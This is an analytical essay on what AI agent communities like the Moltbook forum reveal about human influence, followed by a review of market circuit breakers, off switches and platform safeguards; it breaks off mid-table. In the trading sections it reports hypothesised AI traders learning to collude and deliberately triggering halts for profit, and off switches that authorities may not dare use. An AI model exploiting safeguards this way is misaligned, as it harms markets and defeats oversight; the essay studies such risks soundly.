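Agents could also make public opinion easier to read. Few residents will fill in a council's survey about a bus stop, and those who do are often the angriest. If each resident had an agent that knew their views and reported them faithfully, the council could hear from almost everyone and ask follow-up questions without taking up more of their time. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) tested part of this idea with agents built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The agents predicted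 people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Most people would spend far less than two hours telling an agent their views, and an agent that has never heard its owner mention buses has to guess, probably in much the same way as every other agent built on the same model. An agent could avoid this by answering "don't know" or by asking its owner. The council could also check with a random sample of residents directly, to see whether the agents' answers change when the residents change their minds.

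## What happened to human input on a social network of AI agents

Moltbook, an online forum that opened on January 28, 2026, allows only AI agents to post, comment or vote. People may read it but must go through an agent to say anything. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, counted 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by October 6. The forum is the closest thing so far to a live test of what happens to human input when agents write nearly everything. The test is imperfect because people found ways to post directly and outsiders can't see what owners told their agents.

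### How owners reached the forum

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that an owner installs on a computer and connects to a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. The owner can describe the agent's character in a text file. The Moltbook add-on is a page of instructions telling the agent to add the forum to its recurring tasks. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a scheduler starts the agent every 30 minutes by default. The agent downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post, then stops until the next run.

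An owner can write an agent's character file once and leave the agent alone, or tell it to post something specific right now. The company that runs Moltbook can also influence agents by rewriting the checklist that every agent downloads. The owners' files stay on their own machines, as *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) points out, so researchers have to guess from an agent's public behaviour how much its owner influenced a post.

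Within days of the launch, the security firm Wiz found that anyone could read Moltbook's database. The flaw exposed private messages, more than 6,000 email addresses and over a million login credentials, according to the Reuters report *Meta acquires AI agent social network Moltbook* (Sriram, 2026). Anyone with those credentials could post as somebody else's agent. The database also showed that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 agents per person.

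That ratio makes the forum look more concentrated than it was, because most registered agents never posted or commented. De Marzo and colleagues found only about 185,000 that had. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) is the best-known attempt to separate the owners' influence from the agents' own behaviour. In its data, 55,932 agents were active in the first two weeks, and they belonged to 18,651 owner accounts, or about three agents per account.

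Meta bought Moltbook on March 10, 2026, and hired its founders. The forum is still running, but the number of agents active in a week has fallen by more than 90% from its peak of about 124,000 during the launch. By early October, the agents were writing roughly 10,000 posts a day, and only a few dozen new agents a day were joining in.

### Telling human prompting from the clock

In Moltbook's first weeks, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. Many commentators suspected that people were behind it. *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article in which one software executive claimed that "nothing happens without explicit human direction." That can't be literally true of an agent that wakes on a schedule while its owner is asleep, so the useful question is how much of the activity owners prompted.

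Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell autonomous agents from those prompted by humans. An agent that acts only when its scheduler wakes it should post at steady intervals, while an owner can give orders at any hour. Li measured this regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours also average four hours, but their coefficient is about 1.2. Li treated a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a value above 1 as a sign of human prompting.

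The paper exists in an early version, which covers about ten days, and a revised one, which covers 14 days and 226,938 posts. The revised version sorts the authors as follows:

| Gaps between posts | Li's reading | Authors | Share of all authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular (below 0.5) | Autonomous | 1,510 | 2.7% |
| In between | Unclear | 2,941 | 5.3% |
| Irregular (above 1) | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 9.6% |
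| Fewer than five posts | Not classified | 46,094 | 82.4% |

Among the authors with enough posts to classify, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 15.3% autonomous. Another 30% fell in between, compared with 37% in the early version.

Irregular posting is weak evidence of human involvement, though, because the checklist lets an agent that wakes regularly decide each time whether to post. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability *q*, independently of its earlier choices. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between its posts is then √(1 − *q*). If it posts half the time, the coefficient is 0.71, which puts the agent in the unclear group even though its owner never intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three wakings out of four. The test therefore probably misses many autonomous agents.

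This simple model never gives a value above 1, so it can't explain the irregular group, but a long interruption can. In early February, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours to repair the security flaw. (The start and end times in the revised paper are almost 68 hours apart, so one of the dates is probably wrong.) An agent with ten gaps of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 1.5. The method description mentions excluding gaps shorter than a second but not the shutdown, so an agent that posted at perfectly regular intervals before and after the shutdown could end up in the human-influenced group.

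The shutdown is also the main check on the method. Moltbook reset every agent's credentials, and owners had to set them up again. Li reasoned that owners who were actively prompting their agents would notice first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But if an agent had also posted before the shutdown, the long gap would make its timing look irregular whether or not its owner was prompting it. The 36.9% also seems to come from the early version, and the contrast is smaller with the revised figure of 54.8%.

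Using only posts from February 3 to 6, a period that excludes the gap, Li classified 47.9% of authors as autonomous. Li's explanation is that scheduled agents needed no manual help to resume, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that every agent needed new credentials.

In the early version, owners' profiles and the content of posts also supported the timing evidence. Agents with irregular timing more often belonged to throwaway accounts and posted more promotional material. With more data, that agreement almost disappeared. Li acknowledges this in the revised paper and relies on the shutdown instead. Li wrote it in under three weeks with a lot of help from AI tools and warns that errors may remain.

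### Who started the famous episodes

The paper's most quoted finding is that no viral episode began with a clearly autonomous agent. Li searched for the first post on each of six themes, checked how regularly its author posted, and compared how common the theme was before and after the shutdown.

| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the restart |
|---|---|---|
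| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| "Crustafarianism", a crustacean-themed religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" as a name for the owner | Not classified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the four first authors that could be classified was autonomous. But only 15.3% of all classified authors were autonomous, so four picked at random would include no autonomous agent about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). The timing therefore adds little evidence here, even if the method works.

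Li interprets the falls after the restart as a sign that these themes needed people to keep them going. But the share of "my human" fell further than that of consciousness, the religion or cryptocurrency, even though the phrase came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. A theme could evidently collapse after the restart even if no owner had promoted it by hand.

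Tracing individual posts gives better evidence that people were behind the famous episodes. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute checked several of the most widely shared screenshots and found that some came from human marketing accounts and others showed posts that had never existed on Moltbook. People outside the forum also chose which screenshots to share, so an autonomous agent might have written something just as strange that nobody passed on.

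Some people instead posted large numbers of comments. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of those in the early version's data, almost all of them on February 5. After that day, the accounts almost stopped commenting, and their share of the collected comments fell to 0.5%. When two of the accounts commented on the same post, the second typically followed the first by 12 seconds, which suggests a script. Li concludes that one person ran all four, although their comments were more varied than those of ordinary agents. Their share of all comments on the forum is less certain, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 2.2 million comments on the busiest day of that week, more than five times as many as Li had collected for the whole period.

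### How far a post's influence reached

The early version of Li's paper also reports that human influence halves every 0.65 reply levels. A direct reply to a post is one level down, and a reply to that reply is two. The share left after *d* levels is 0.5 raised to the power *d*/0.65, which gives 34% after one reply and 12% after two. The revised version replaces this figure with separate half-lives for the two groups of authors:

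| Threads | Half-life in reply levels | Left after one reply | Left after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, both groups | 0.65 | 34% | 12% |
| Revised, human-influenced authors | 0.58 | 30% | 9% |
| Revised, autonomous authors | 0.72 | 38% | 15% |

At face value, this fits the finding about viral episodes. Owners would choose the forum's topics by starting threads, and their influence would fade as agents replied to each other. For example, a kettle owner could get a complaint about the leak to the top of the feed, but two replies down the agents would be talking about something else.

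The half-life doesn't measure influence. Li fitted the curves to features of the text, and the one the paper reports in detail is length. In the early version, posts by human-prompted authors averaged 108 words, and replies two levels down averaged 19. For autonomous authors, the figures were 113 and 22. Length fell about as fast without human prompting, so most of this "decay" is the difference between a post and a short reply.

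The revised word counts don't follow the curve. In threads by human-influenced authors, posts averaged 119 words, direct replies 65, and replies to those 16. With a half-life of 0.58, each drop should be about 30% of the one before, so after a first drop of 54 words, the second should have been about 16, but it was 49. In the autonomous threads, direct replies were about as long as the posts, at 68 words against 67, and replies to those averaged 38. The analysis also covers only 267 threads.

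Li also tracked strongly promotional content, which is closer to something an owner might want. It made up 21.8% of posts, 27.8% of direct replies and 7.2% of replies two levels down. The increase in direct replies doesn't show that agents were passing on the advertising in the post, because advertisers also wrote replies. But it doesn't fit a two-thirds loss of human influence at the first reply.

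Conversations between people also drift from their starting point, and Li had no human forum for comparison. The paper contrasts the half-life with studies in which influence spread through several steps of a human network, but one of those tracked the spread of obesity through a social network over 32 years, which provides little evidence about how long an online thread stays on topic. A proper test would have to vary the human input. Researchers could have some owners' agents post that a kettle leaks and others post that it works, then check whether a reader who saw only the second-level replies could tell which post they came from.

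There is therefore reasonably good evidence, mainly from the traced screenshots, that people set off much of what made Moltbook famous. The evidence that their influence then halved every 0.65 replies is weak, and their influence may have faded faster or hardly at all.

### Agents that rarely answered back

Moltbook had few long chains of replies along which influence could spread. Zerhoudi and colleagues studied 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from its first 40 days. In 85.6% of conversations, no reply received a reply. Only 8.6% of authors returned to a thread they had started, compared with 30% to 40% on Reddit, the human forum that Moltbook imitates. When one agent commented on another's post, the other commented on one of the first agent's posts in return 3.3% of the time, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

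*Fast Response or Silence* (2026) found that comments came quickly or not at all. The typical first comment arrived 55 seconds after the post. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments on a post was roughly inversely proportional to its age, so a ten-hour-old post got them about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. The pattern is nearly the same on Twitter, so this decline isn't unique to agents.

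Many comments also had little to do with the post above them. Zerhoudi and colleagues trained a program to recognise arguments, and it found no support, objection or other argumentative link in 64.6% of cases. Open disagreement was very rare. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compared replies on Moltbook with those on PTT, a Taiwanese forum for people, and found that the odds of a reply challenging someone were about a third as high on Moltbook. Other agents would seldom have corrected an agent that wrongly praised the leaking kettle.

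Attention was highly unequal. Li cites an early count that put the inequality of upvotes at 0.979, on a scale where 0 means every account gets the same number and 1 means one account gets them all. Most comments (97.3%) received no upvotes. A large part of the forum could see an owner's post if it reached the top, but the other agents overlooked nearly everyone else's input.

### Why there was no runaway feedback

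These results are some evidence against the fear that agents will amplify one another's activity as trading programs did in the Flash Crash. In the early version of Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post. The other 6.2% replied to comments, so the average comment drew about 0.06 further comments. If we treat this figure as a branching ratio, like the one in the Hawkes process, replies to comments add only about 7% to the number of direct replies to posts. The true figure is probably higher, because the deepest parts of long threads were hard to download.

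De Marzo and colleagues had more complete threads and also found no sign that the system was near the critical point. Only 13% of threads with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies, but the typical thread was three levels deep however many comments it had. A thread with ten times as many comments was about 1.3 times as deep and 12.6 times as wide. In a branching process at the critical point, depth and width would each have been about 3.2 times as large.

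Reply chains are only one route for feedback, however. An agent might read a post and write a new post on the same subject, and none of these figures would include that reaction. Moltbook agents also had nothing at stake when they agreed with or ignored one another, whereas the quant funds of 2007 sold because they were losing borrowed money, and the agents in the naming game scored points for matching one another.

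Zerhoudi and colleagues trace the biggest sudden swings in the forum's activity to the company's instructions. On February 11 and 12, new posts jumped to almost 149,000 a day while comments fell below 10,000. After a redesign of the checklist on March 1, posts halved. The researchers compared 41 archived copies of the instruction files and found that hard limits, such as a cap on how often an agent could post, changed behaviour at once. Advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until it became a step in the checklist.

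The clearest case of human influence on Moltbook came from whoever edited the checklist. One change reached every agent that downloaded the file, without any agent having to persuade another. Owners' descriptions of their agents seem to have had much less influence. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched the profile on their page, though agents may have written some of those profiles themselves.

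The models may also have pulled the conversation in a common direction. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that people on Reddit respond to particular personal or cultural situations, whereas agents on Moltbook often turn the same broad subjects into discussions of AI identity or meaning. This looks like the shared bias *m* in the kettle example, which can displace the human signal even if the agents ignore one another. Checking this would require knowing which model each agent used. The public data have a field for the software behind each account, but *Do AI Agents Gossip?* found it empty for all 171,700 accounts in its sample.

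### Whether the pattern lasted

Most of these findings come from the first weeks, when many owners were trying the forum out, but later data are similar. De Marzo and colleagues compared posts from the middle of each month from February to August and found that attention faded in the same way every time.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compared Moltbook up to July 31 with Reddit over six months in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create their own communities. About 75% of Moltbook accounts had never commented, compared with 59% on Reddit. The typical pattern on Moltbook was one agent commenting on two others, neither of which responded, while two-way exchanges were more common on Reddit.

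Di Ciocco and colleagues also measured how far the posts in a community strayed from the subject in its name. The distance was greater on Moltbook from early on and tended to grow over the six months, while on Reddit it stayed about the same. A community's name roughly indicates what its founder wanted members to discuss, so this may be better evidence of fading influence than Li's word counts. But most founders were presumably agents, and the study can't show how many were following an owner's wishes.

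Evidence from other platforms is limited. *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) examined how strongly a community's past carries over into its present. New human communities showed clear carry-over within their first eight weeks, but Moltbook did not at a similar age. A partial check on Chirper, another social network for agents, was consistent with this. The paper suggests this may be because the models behind these agents don't learn from what happens on the platform, and each agent works mainly from its current conversation. It can't rule out that agent communities take longer to settle.

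Newer models and longer memory could change this. Some owners have probably switched to newer models since January. Results stayed stable through the summer, so the switch may have made little difference, but without a record of which owners use which models, nobody can separate the models' effect from other causes. OpenClaw agents can keep notes between sessions, though the notes seldom hold a full history of what the agent has read. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026), published in November, still describes how much of the activity owners direct as difficult to determine from public traces alone. Another download of the forum's posts could settle less than an experiment that recorded each owner's instructions and gave some agents a lasting memory and a reason to answer one another.

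## Trading halts, speed limits and off switches in markets

For decades, financial markets have relied on hard limits similar to Moltbook's cap on posting. The best known is the circuit breaker, a rule that automatically pauses or limits activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US exchanges adopted their first in 1988, after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost more than 20% in a day. Such rules work even if no one understands what a trading program is doing, which makes them attractive for controlling AI agents. But traders who see a halt coming may change their behavior in anticipation.

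### When US markets stop

Some US halts stop trading across the whole market, and others stop it in a single stock. The thresholds below come from the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) and, for overnight trading, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026).

| What starts the halt | What stops | For how long |
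|---|---|---|
| The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below its last close, between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | All US shares and share options | At least 15 minutes |
| The S&P 500 falls 20% below its last close | All US shares and share options | The rest of the day |
| A share's best bid or offer stays at the edge of its price band for 15 seconds | That share | Five minutes |
| At night, the share's listing exchange decides to halt it | That share | The rest of the night |

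The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. After a halt, trading restarts with an auction. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the halt, and the exchange then matches the remaining orders at a single price. On two of NYSE's exchanges, that price must fall within set limits. If it doesn't, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later.

The exchanges proposed the price bands for single shares in 2011, in response to the Flash Crash. A computer averages the price of each share's trades over the previous five minutes and sets a band around that average. For most large companies the band is 5% either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer drops to $23.75, trading in the share pauses unless traders buy the whole offer or its owner cancels it within 15 seconds.

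Those 15 seconds are usually enough to avoid a pause. In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, but only 10,763 pauses followed. The bands also move with the price, so they stop only sudden changes. For example, a share that lost 1% every five minutes would lose more than half its value in a day without triggering a pause.

### Trading through the night

Several US exchanges, including Nasdaq, scheduled 23-hour weekday trading to start at 9 p.m. on Sunday, December 6, 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The main aim is to serve investors overseas. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026) describes a one-hour break from 8 p.m. for maintenance and changes such as share splits. Existing overnight venues handled only 0.8% of US share trading in the second quarter of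 2026, up from 0.1% in 2021.

The 7% and 13% halts and the daytime bands don't apply at night. In August 2026 the SEC approved the first overnight bands, which stay fixed from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. The lower limit is 20% below the day's closing price or the last sale by 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closed at $50 and last sold for $52 by 7:45 p.m. could trade between $40 and $62.40 overnight.

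Trading doesn't pause when a price reaches the edge of an overnight band, so a price could drop by almost 20% in seconds without a halt. The daytime rules would prevent this for most shares. The listing exchange can halt trading in a share if it thinks the band is keeping the price from adjusting. The halt then lasts until the night session ends, when more buyers are likely to be around. The exchanges plan to propose permanent rules once they have data. Separately, they have been agreeing on common criteria for halting and resuming trading (Cboe, 2026).

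### Limits on a single firm

Market-wide halts act after prices have moved, but a limit on one firm can block its orders before they reach the market. Advocates of such limits usually cite Knight Capital, which was one of the largest US market makers in 2012.

On August 1 of that year, Knight began using new software on its order-routing servers, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the eight. On that server, a signal meant for the new program activated an old one that the firm had stopped using years before. The old program sent out small orders to fill a customer's larger one, but the part that should have stopped it once the larger order was filled no longer worked. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight received 212 customer orders over 45 minutes and made more than 4 million trades in response, or almost 19,000 per order. It lost more than $460 million.

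Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working, which activated the old program there too.

A US rule already required brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange and to block any that broke a financial limit or looked like mistakes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million for failing to comply. European rules also require an off switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. Another European control disables a program after a set number of repeated trades until a staff member turns it back on.

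Cancelling orders doesn't undo trades. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and bets against another $3.15 billion of shares. Using an off switch in the first minute would have prevented most of that, but somebody would still have had to sell what the firm had already bought. Limits on single firms also can't stop a crash caused by the way firms' trades interact. In May 2010, each high-frequency trader could have stayed within a sensible limit while the price collapsed.

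### Removing the reward for speed

Other proposals change how trading works throughout the day. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) addresses a flaw in the ordinary order book. When the E-mini futures contract rises, offers to sell the index fund SPY are briefly priced too low. Market makers rush to cancel their offers while other firms rush to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so whoever is a millionth of a second faster wins. Market makers lose some of these races and charge everyone else a little more to cover the losses.

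Between 2005 and 2011, the typical duration of an opportunity of this kind fell from 97 milliseconds to seven. Faster computers changed who profited from these opportunities, but the profit on each one stayed almost the same.

Budish and his co-authors propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is a ten-thousandth of a second faster than another would benefit from its speed only when news arrives in the last ten-thousandth of a second before an auction, or 0.1% of the time. Otherwise both firms' orders are in the same batch, and the firm offering the better price wins.

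A person wouldn't notice the delay, but exchanges have shown little interest. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders every five seconds until March 2020 and then switched to continuous trading. The US exchange IEX uses a milder speed limit, which delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second.

Brunnermeier sees another use for batch auctions. Combined with random auction times and less detailed public data, they would make it harder for colluding programs to identify and quickly punish any program that stopped colluding. Neither use addresses correlated errors, because agents that overvalue the same share will overpay in a batch auction too.

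### Why a halt can calm a market or hurry its fall

Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare a market crash to a bank run. Each investor sells because others are selling, even if nobody has learned anything bad about the companies. A pause gives people time to check for news and lets slower buyers come back. (The futures price in the Flash Crash began to recover after a pause of only five seconds.)

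But the prospect of a halt can make traders rush to sell, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6% and a fund needs to sell some shares today. It thinks there is a 40% chance of a halt and that being stuck would cost it 1% of the shares' value, so it will accept a price up to 0.4% lower to sell immediately. That sale brings the market closer to the threshold, so the next fund puts the chance at 60% and will accept a price up to 0.6% lower.

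*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a halt rule. During a halt, investors can't adjust their holdings if more news arrives. As a halt approaches, fewer of them want to hold shares when it begins, so the price has to fall further to attract buyers. Volatility and trading increase, and large falls become more likely than large rises. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that the rule makes the market more likely to reach the threshold that triggers a halt.

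In the model, the overall effect of a halt depends on why people trade, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt blocks useful trades if people trade mostly to share risk, but it can protect them if they mostly speculate on mistaken beliefs.

The researchers tested the model on trades in the E-mini contract from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a threshold, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, as the model predicts. This is limited evidence for the model, because a market approaches the threshold only by falling, and volatility usually rises in falling markets anyway. The 3:25 p.m. cut-off allows a cleaner test, because if fear of a halt is the cause, a market that is down 6% should be calmer at 3:30 than at 3:20. But days with such large falls are rare.

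*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports Hui Chen's view that thresholds should depend on how much a market normally moves. By a rough calculation, a market whose daily price changes followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1% would end a day more than 5% down about once in 3.5 million days. With a standard deviation of 2.5%, it would do so about once in 44 days. Real markets have extreme days far more often than a bell curve predicts, but the same threshold could still halt trading only in emergencies in one country and regularly in another.

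Chen also suggests that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone, but detecting those signs may take too long. Aldridge calculates how much data it takes to tell whether traders are following the crowd or betting against it. If these traders move the price by a tenth as much as typical news does, a test that is right 95% of the time needs between 80 and 2,700 observations. With one observation a minute, that takes between 80 minutes and seven trading days, whereas the main fall in the Flash Crash took about 13 minutes.

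### The four halts of March 2020

Before 2020, the US market-wide halt had been used only once, in October 1997. Then the 7% rule stopped trading four times in ten days as COVID-19 spread. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times:

| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | After trading resumed | Change at close |
|---|---|---|---|
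| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Rose at first | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Recovered a little, then fell | −9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, then fell late in the day | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −5.2% |

The working group judged the halts by whether trading became more orderly, and concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices moved less from second to second after the reopening auctions, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On three of the four days, the market still closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The pandemic was real news that prices needed to reflect, so these further falls don't mean the halts failed.

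The working group consisted of the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading firms, so it was assessing its own members' rules. It also couldn't see how the same mornings would have gone without a halt. Markets are often most volatile just after they open, and three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, so trading might have calmed down anyway. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the market approached the threshold and thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

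WFE, the exchanges' trade association, also studied these halts using detailed trading data. It found that selling pressure eased and prices became more informative afterwards. Traders also tended to hold back just before the halts, which is the opposite of the magnet effect. But this doesn't settle whether the magnet effect exists, because only one of the four halts gives a good view of how traders behave as a halt approaches. That was on March 18, when the market drifted down for two hours. On March 16, there was only about a second of regular trading before the halt.

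The halts also had practical problems. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, stopped its markets by hand about a minute after shares had stopped, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts between the two stops. Since October 2020, futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that investors have a reference price when the share auctions begin.

### Two halts that went wrong

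China introduced a rule for market-wide trading halts on January 4, 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day. The market reached both thresholds that day and again on January 7, when it hit the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Trading on January 7 lasted roughly 15 minutes in total, and the authorities suspended the rule that night.

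The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably a large part of the problem. Once the first halt ended, another fall of about two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do so immediately. In the United States, the first two thresholds are six points apart, and the second halt also lasts only 15 minutes. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues studied trading on both days and also judged the halts a failure.

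China's experience fits the magnet effect but doesn't prove it. Investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency, and there was no similar market without the rule for comparison. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) interprets growing sell orders for Chinese shares as a magnet effect, but sell orders would also grow in a crash without any limits.

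Halting shares one at a time can cause a different problem. On August 24, 2015, US markets opened sharply lower after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 never fell far enough for a market-wide halt, but the single-share rule triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds. An average day in 2025 had about 43 pauses.

Many of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares and trade like a single share. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. That morning, some of those holdings had paused or not yet opened, so the arbitrageurs couldn't tell what the funds were worth or protect themselves by trading the shares, and many stopped buying. One Vanguard fund that holds makers of food and household goods fell 32%, while its holdings fell only 9%. A sudden fall in a fund's price could then pause trading in the fund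 too.

A market-wide halt avoids this because it stops trading in the fund and its holdings at the same time. The exchanges later changed how paused shares reopen, and trading in a share now restarts on its listing exchange before it restarts on others.

### Halts that AI traders can exploit

Brunnermeier accepts that halts have helped contain flash crashes, but he worries that AI traders could learn to exploit the rules. Suppose the S&P 500 is down 6.9% and an agent that has bet on a further fall expects a large buyer to arrive. A modest sale might push the decline to 7%, triggering a halt that keeps the buyer out for 15 minutes. An agent could also trigger a halt to profit from the reopening auction.

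He presents this as a possibility and gives no examples. The simulated traders learned to collude without instructions, which suggests that nobody would have to program this trick. Hiding the exact threshold would make the trick harder, but cautious investors might then start selling at 5%.

Switching off all AI trading would be more drastic than switching off a single firm like Knight. A market maker that had just bought shares might be cut off halfway through selling futures to protect itself, leaving it exposed if prices fell. Lenders might demand more collateral, forcing other traders to sell. Most quotes would also disappear, because programs supply them. Brunnermeier calls the off switch partly an illusion because authorities may not dare to use it once a market depends on AI traders.

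Earlier events support him. In the Flash Crash, some shares sold for a penny after firms' own safety systems had stopped them from trading. In the 2014 bond swing, bank dealers were already quoting poor prices, so they seem unlikely to have replaced the automated firms if those had stopped. The reopening auctions of March 2020 also relied heavily on a few firms, and the five most active participants generally had a larger share than in ordinary opening auctions.

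### Separate venues and human approval

Brunnermeier's alternative is segmentation, dividing a market into separate venues. People would place slow, simple orders in one, and AI agents would do most of the trading in a faster one. If the fast venue failed, the authorities could switch it off and move essential trading to the slow one, which would also keep people in practice at trading. He compares the arrangement to watertight compartments in a ship, which waste space on most voyages.

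Splitting trading between venues lowers liquidity in normal times. In the order book from the start of this text, someone buying 400 shares paid $4,006. If half of each offer moved to another venue, the same purchase would cost $4,011.50, because the buyer would have to buy some shares at $10.05. Trading on a venue without automated market makers could be much more expensive still, because they supply so much of today's liquidity.

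Even if the venues are separate, firms that can trade in both will carry a crash from one to the other, as arbitrageurs did between futures and shares in 2010. But if no firm can trade in both, a large seller in the slow venue will reach only the buyers there. Menkveld and Yueshen blamed the Flash Crash on a breakdown in arbitrage between markets, and arbitrage had also broken down for the funds that collapsed in August 2015. People in the slow venue would probably also watch prices in the fast one, so an error could spread even if no orders passed between them.

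Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person to approve any trade above a certain size. If the threshold is too high, agents make dangerous trades unchecked, and if it is too low, people approve everything without thinking. Someone who had to approve 500 trades in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each. Even with enough time, a person can't properly judge a trade if nobody can explain the agent's reasoning. Requiring approval would then restore liability, because a court would know whom to blame, but people still wouldn't understand or control what the agents do.

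This is a strong objection to relying on approval to catch subtle mistakes, but some mistakes are obvious without an explanation. Nobody needed to understand Knight's code to see that 212 customer orders shouldn't lead to billions of dollars of unwanted shares. A person may also know something the agent doesn't, such as that a client will need cash next week. Someone who is liable also has a reason to insist on an agent with tighter limits.

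### What regulators propose

Official bodies have mostly proposed adapting or monitoring existing safeguards. The International Monetary Fund came closest to proposing new halts. In its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report*, it advised regulators and exchanges to consider new or revised responses to sudden price swings caused by AI trading. It also recommended reviewing how much collateral traders must post.

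The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee shares Brunnermeier's concern about exploitation. In April 2025 it warned that AI models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It decided to monitor the use of AI and consider later whether new rules were needed. In the European Union, regulators can already use the rules on algorithmic trading, which require testing, order limits and off switches whether or not a program uses AI.

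The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has concentrated on missing information. In its reports of November 2024 and October 2025, it called for better data on how financial firms use AI and how much they depend on the same few suppliers. Trading records don't contain this data. European firms must identify the algorithm behind each order, but the identifier doesn't show whether two firms' algorithms run on the same model. If ten firms sold at once, a regulator could see which firms sold but not whether they had separate reasons or had all made the same error.

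## Equivalent safeguards for information platforms

A regulator can halt a market without knowing why ten firms are selling, because everyone can see which prices have fallen and by how much. Forums and social networks have no equivalent of a price. If a thousand accounts say that a town's water is unsafe, the operator can count the posts but can't measure how far the claim is from the truth. A halt on an information platform therefore has to depend on activity, such as how fast a claim is spreading, but true claims can spread as fast as false ones.

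### What a pause would stop

During a trading halt, everyone knows that the last price is out of date, but when a forum pauses replies, people go on reading the last claim. If a false rumour has just reached the top of the page, a pause could leave it there uncorrected. The nearest equivalent of a market's reopening auction would be to ask people for their opinions separately and publish the answers together, so that nobody's answer depends on anyone else's.

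A pause can apply to a single post. *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (2022) models a "virality circuit breaker" that stops a viral post from collecting more than a fixed number of engagements until a moderator approves it. A pause can also apply to a type of activity across a whole forum, as in the illustrative rule in the right-hand column below, which uses invented limits.

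| Part of the rule | US market-wide halt | Forum |
|---|---|---|
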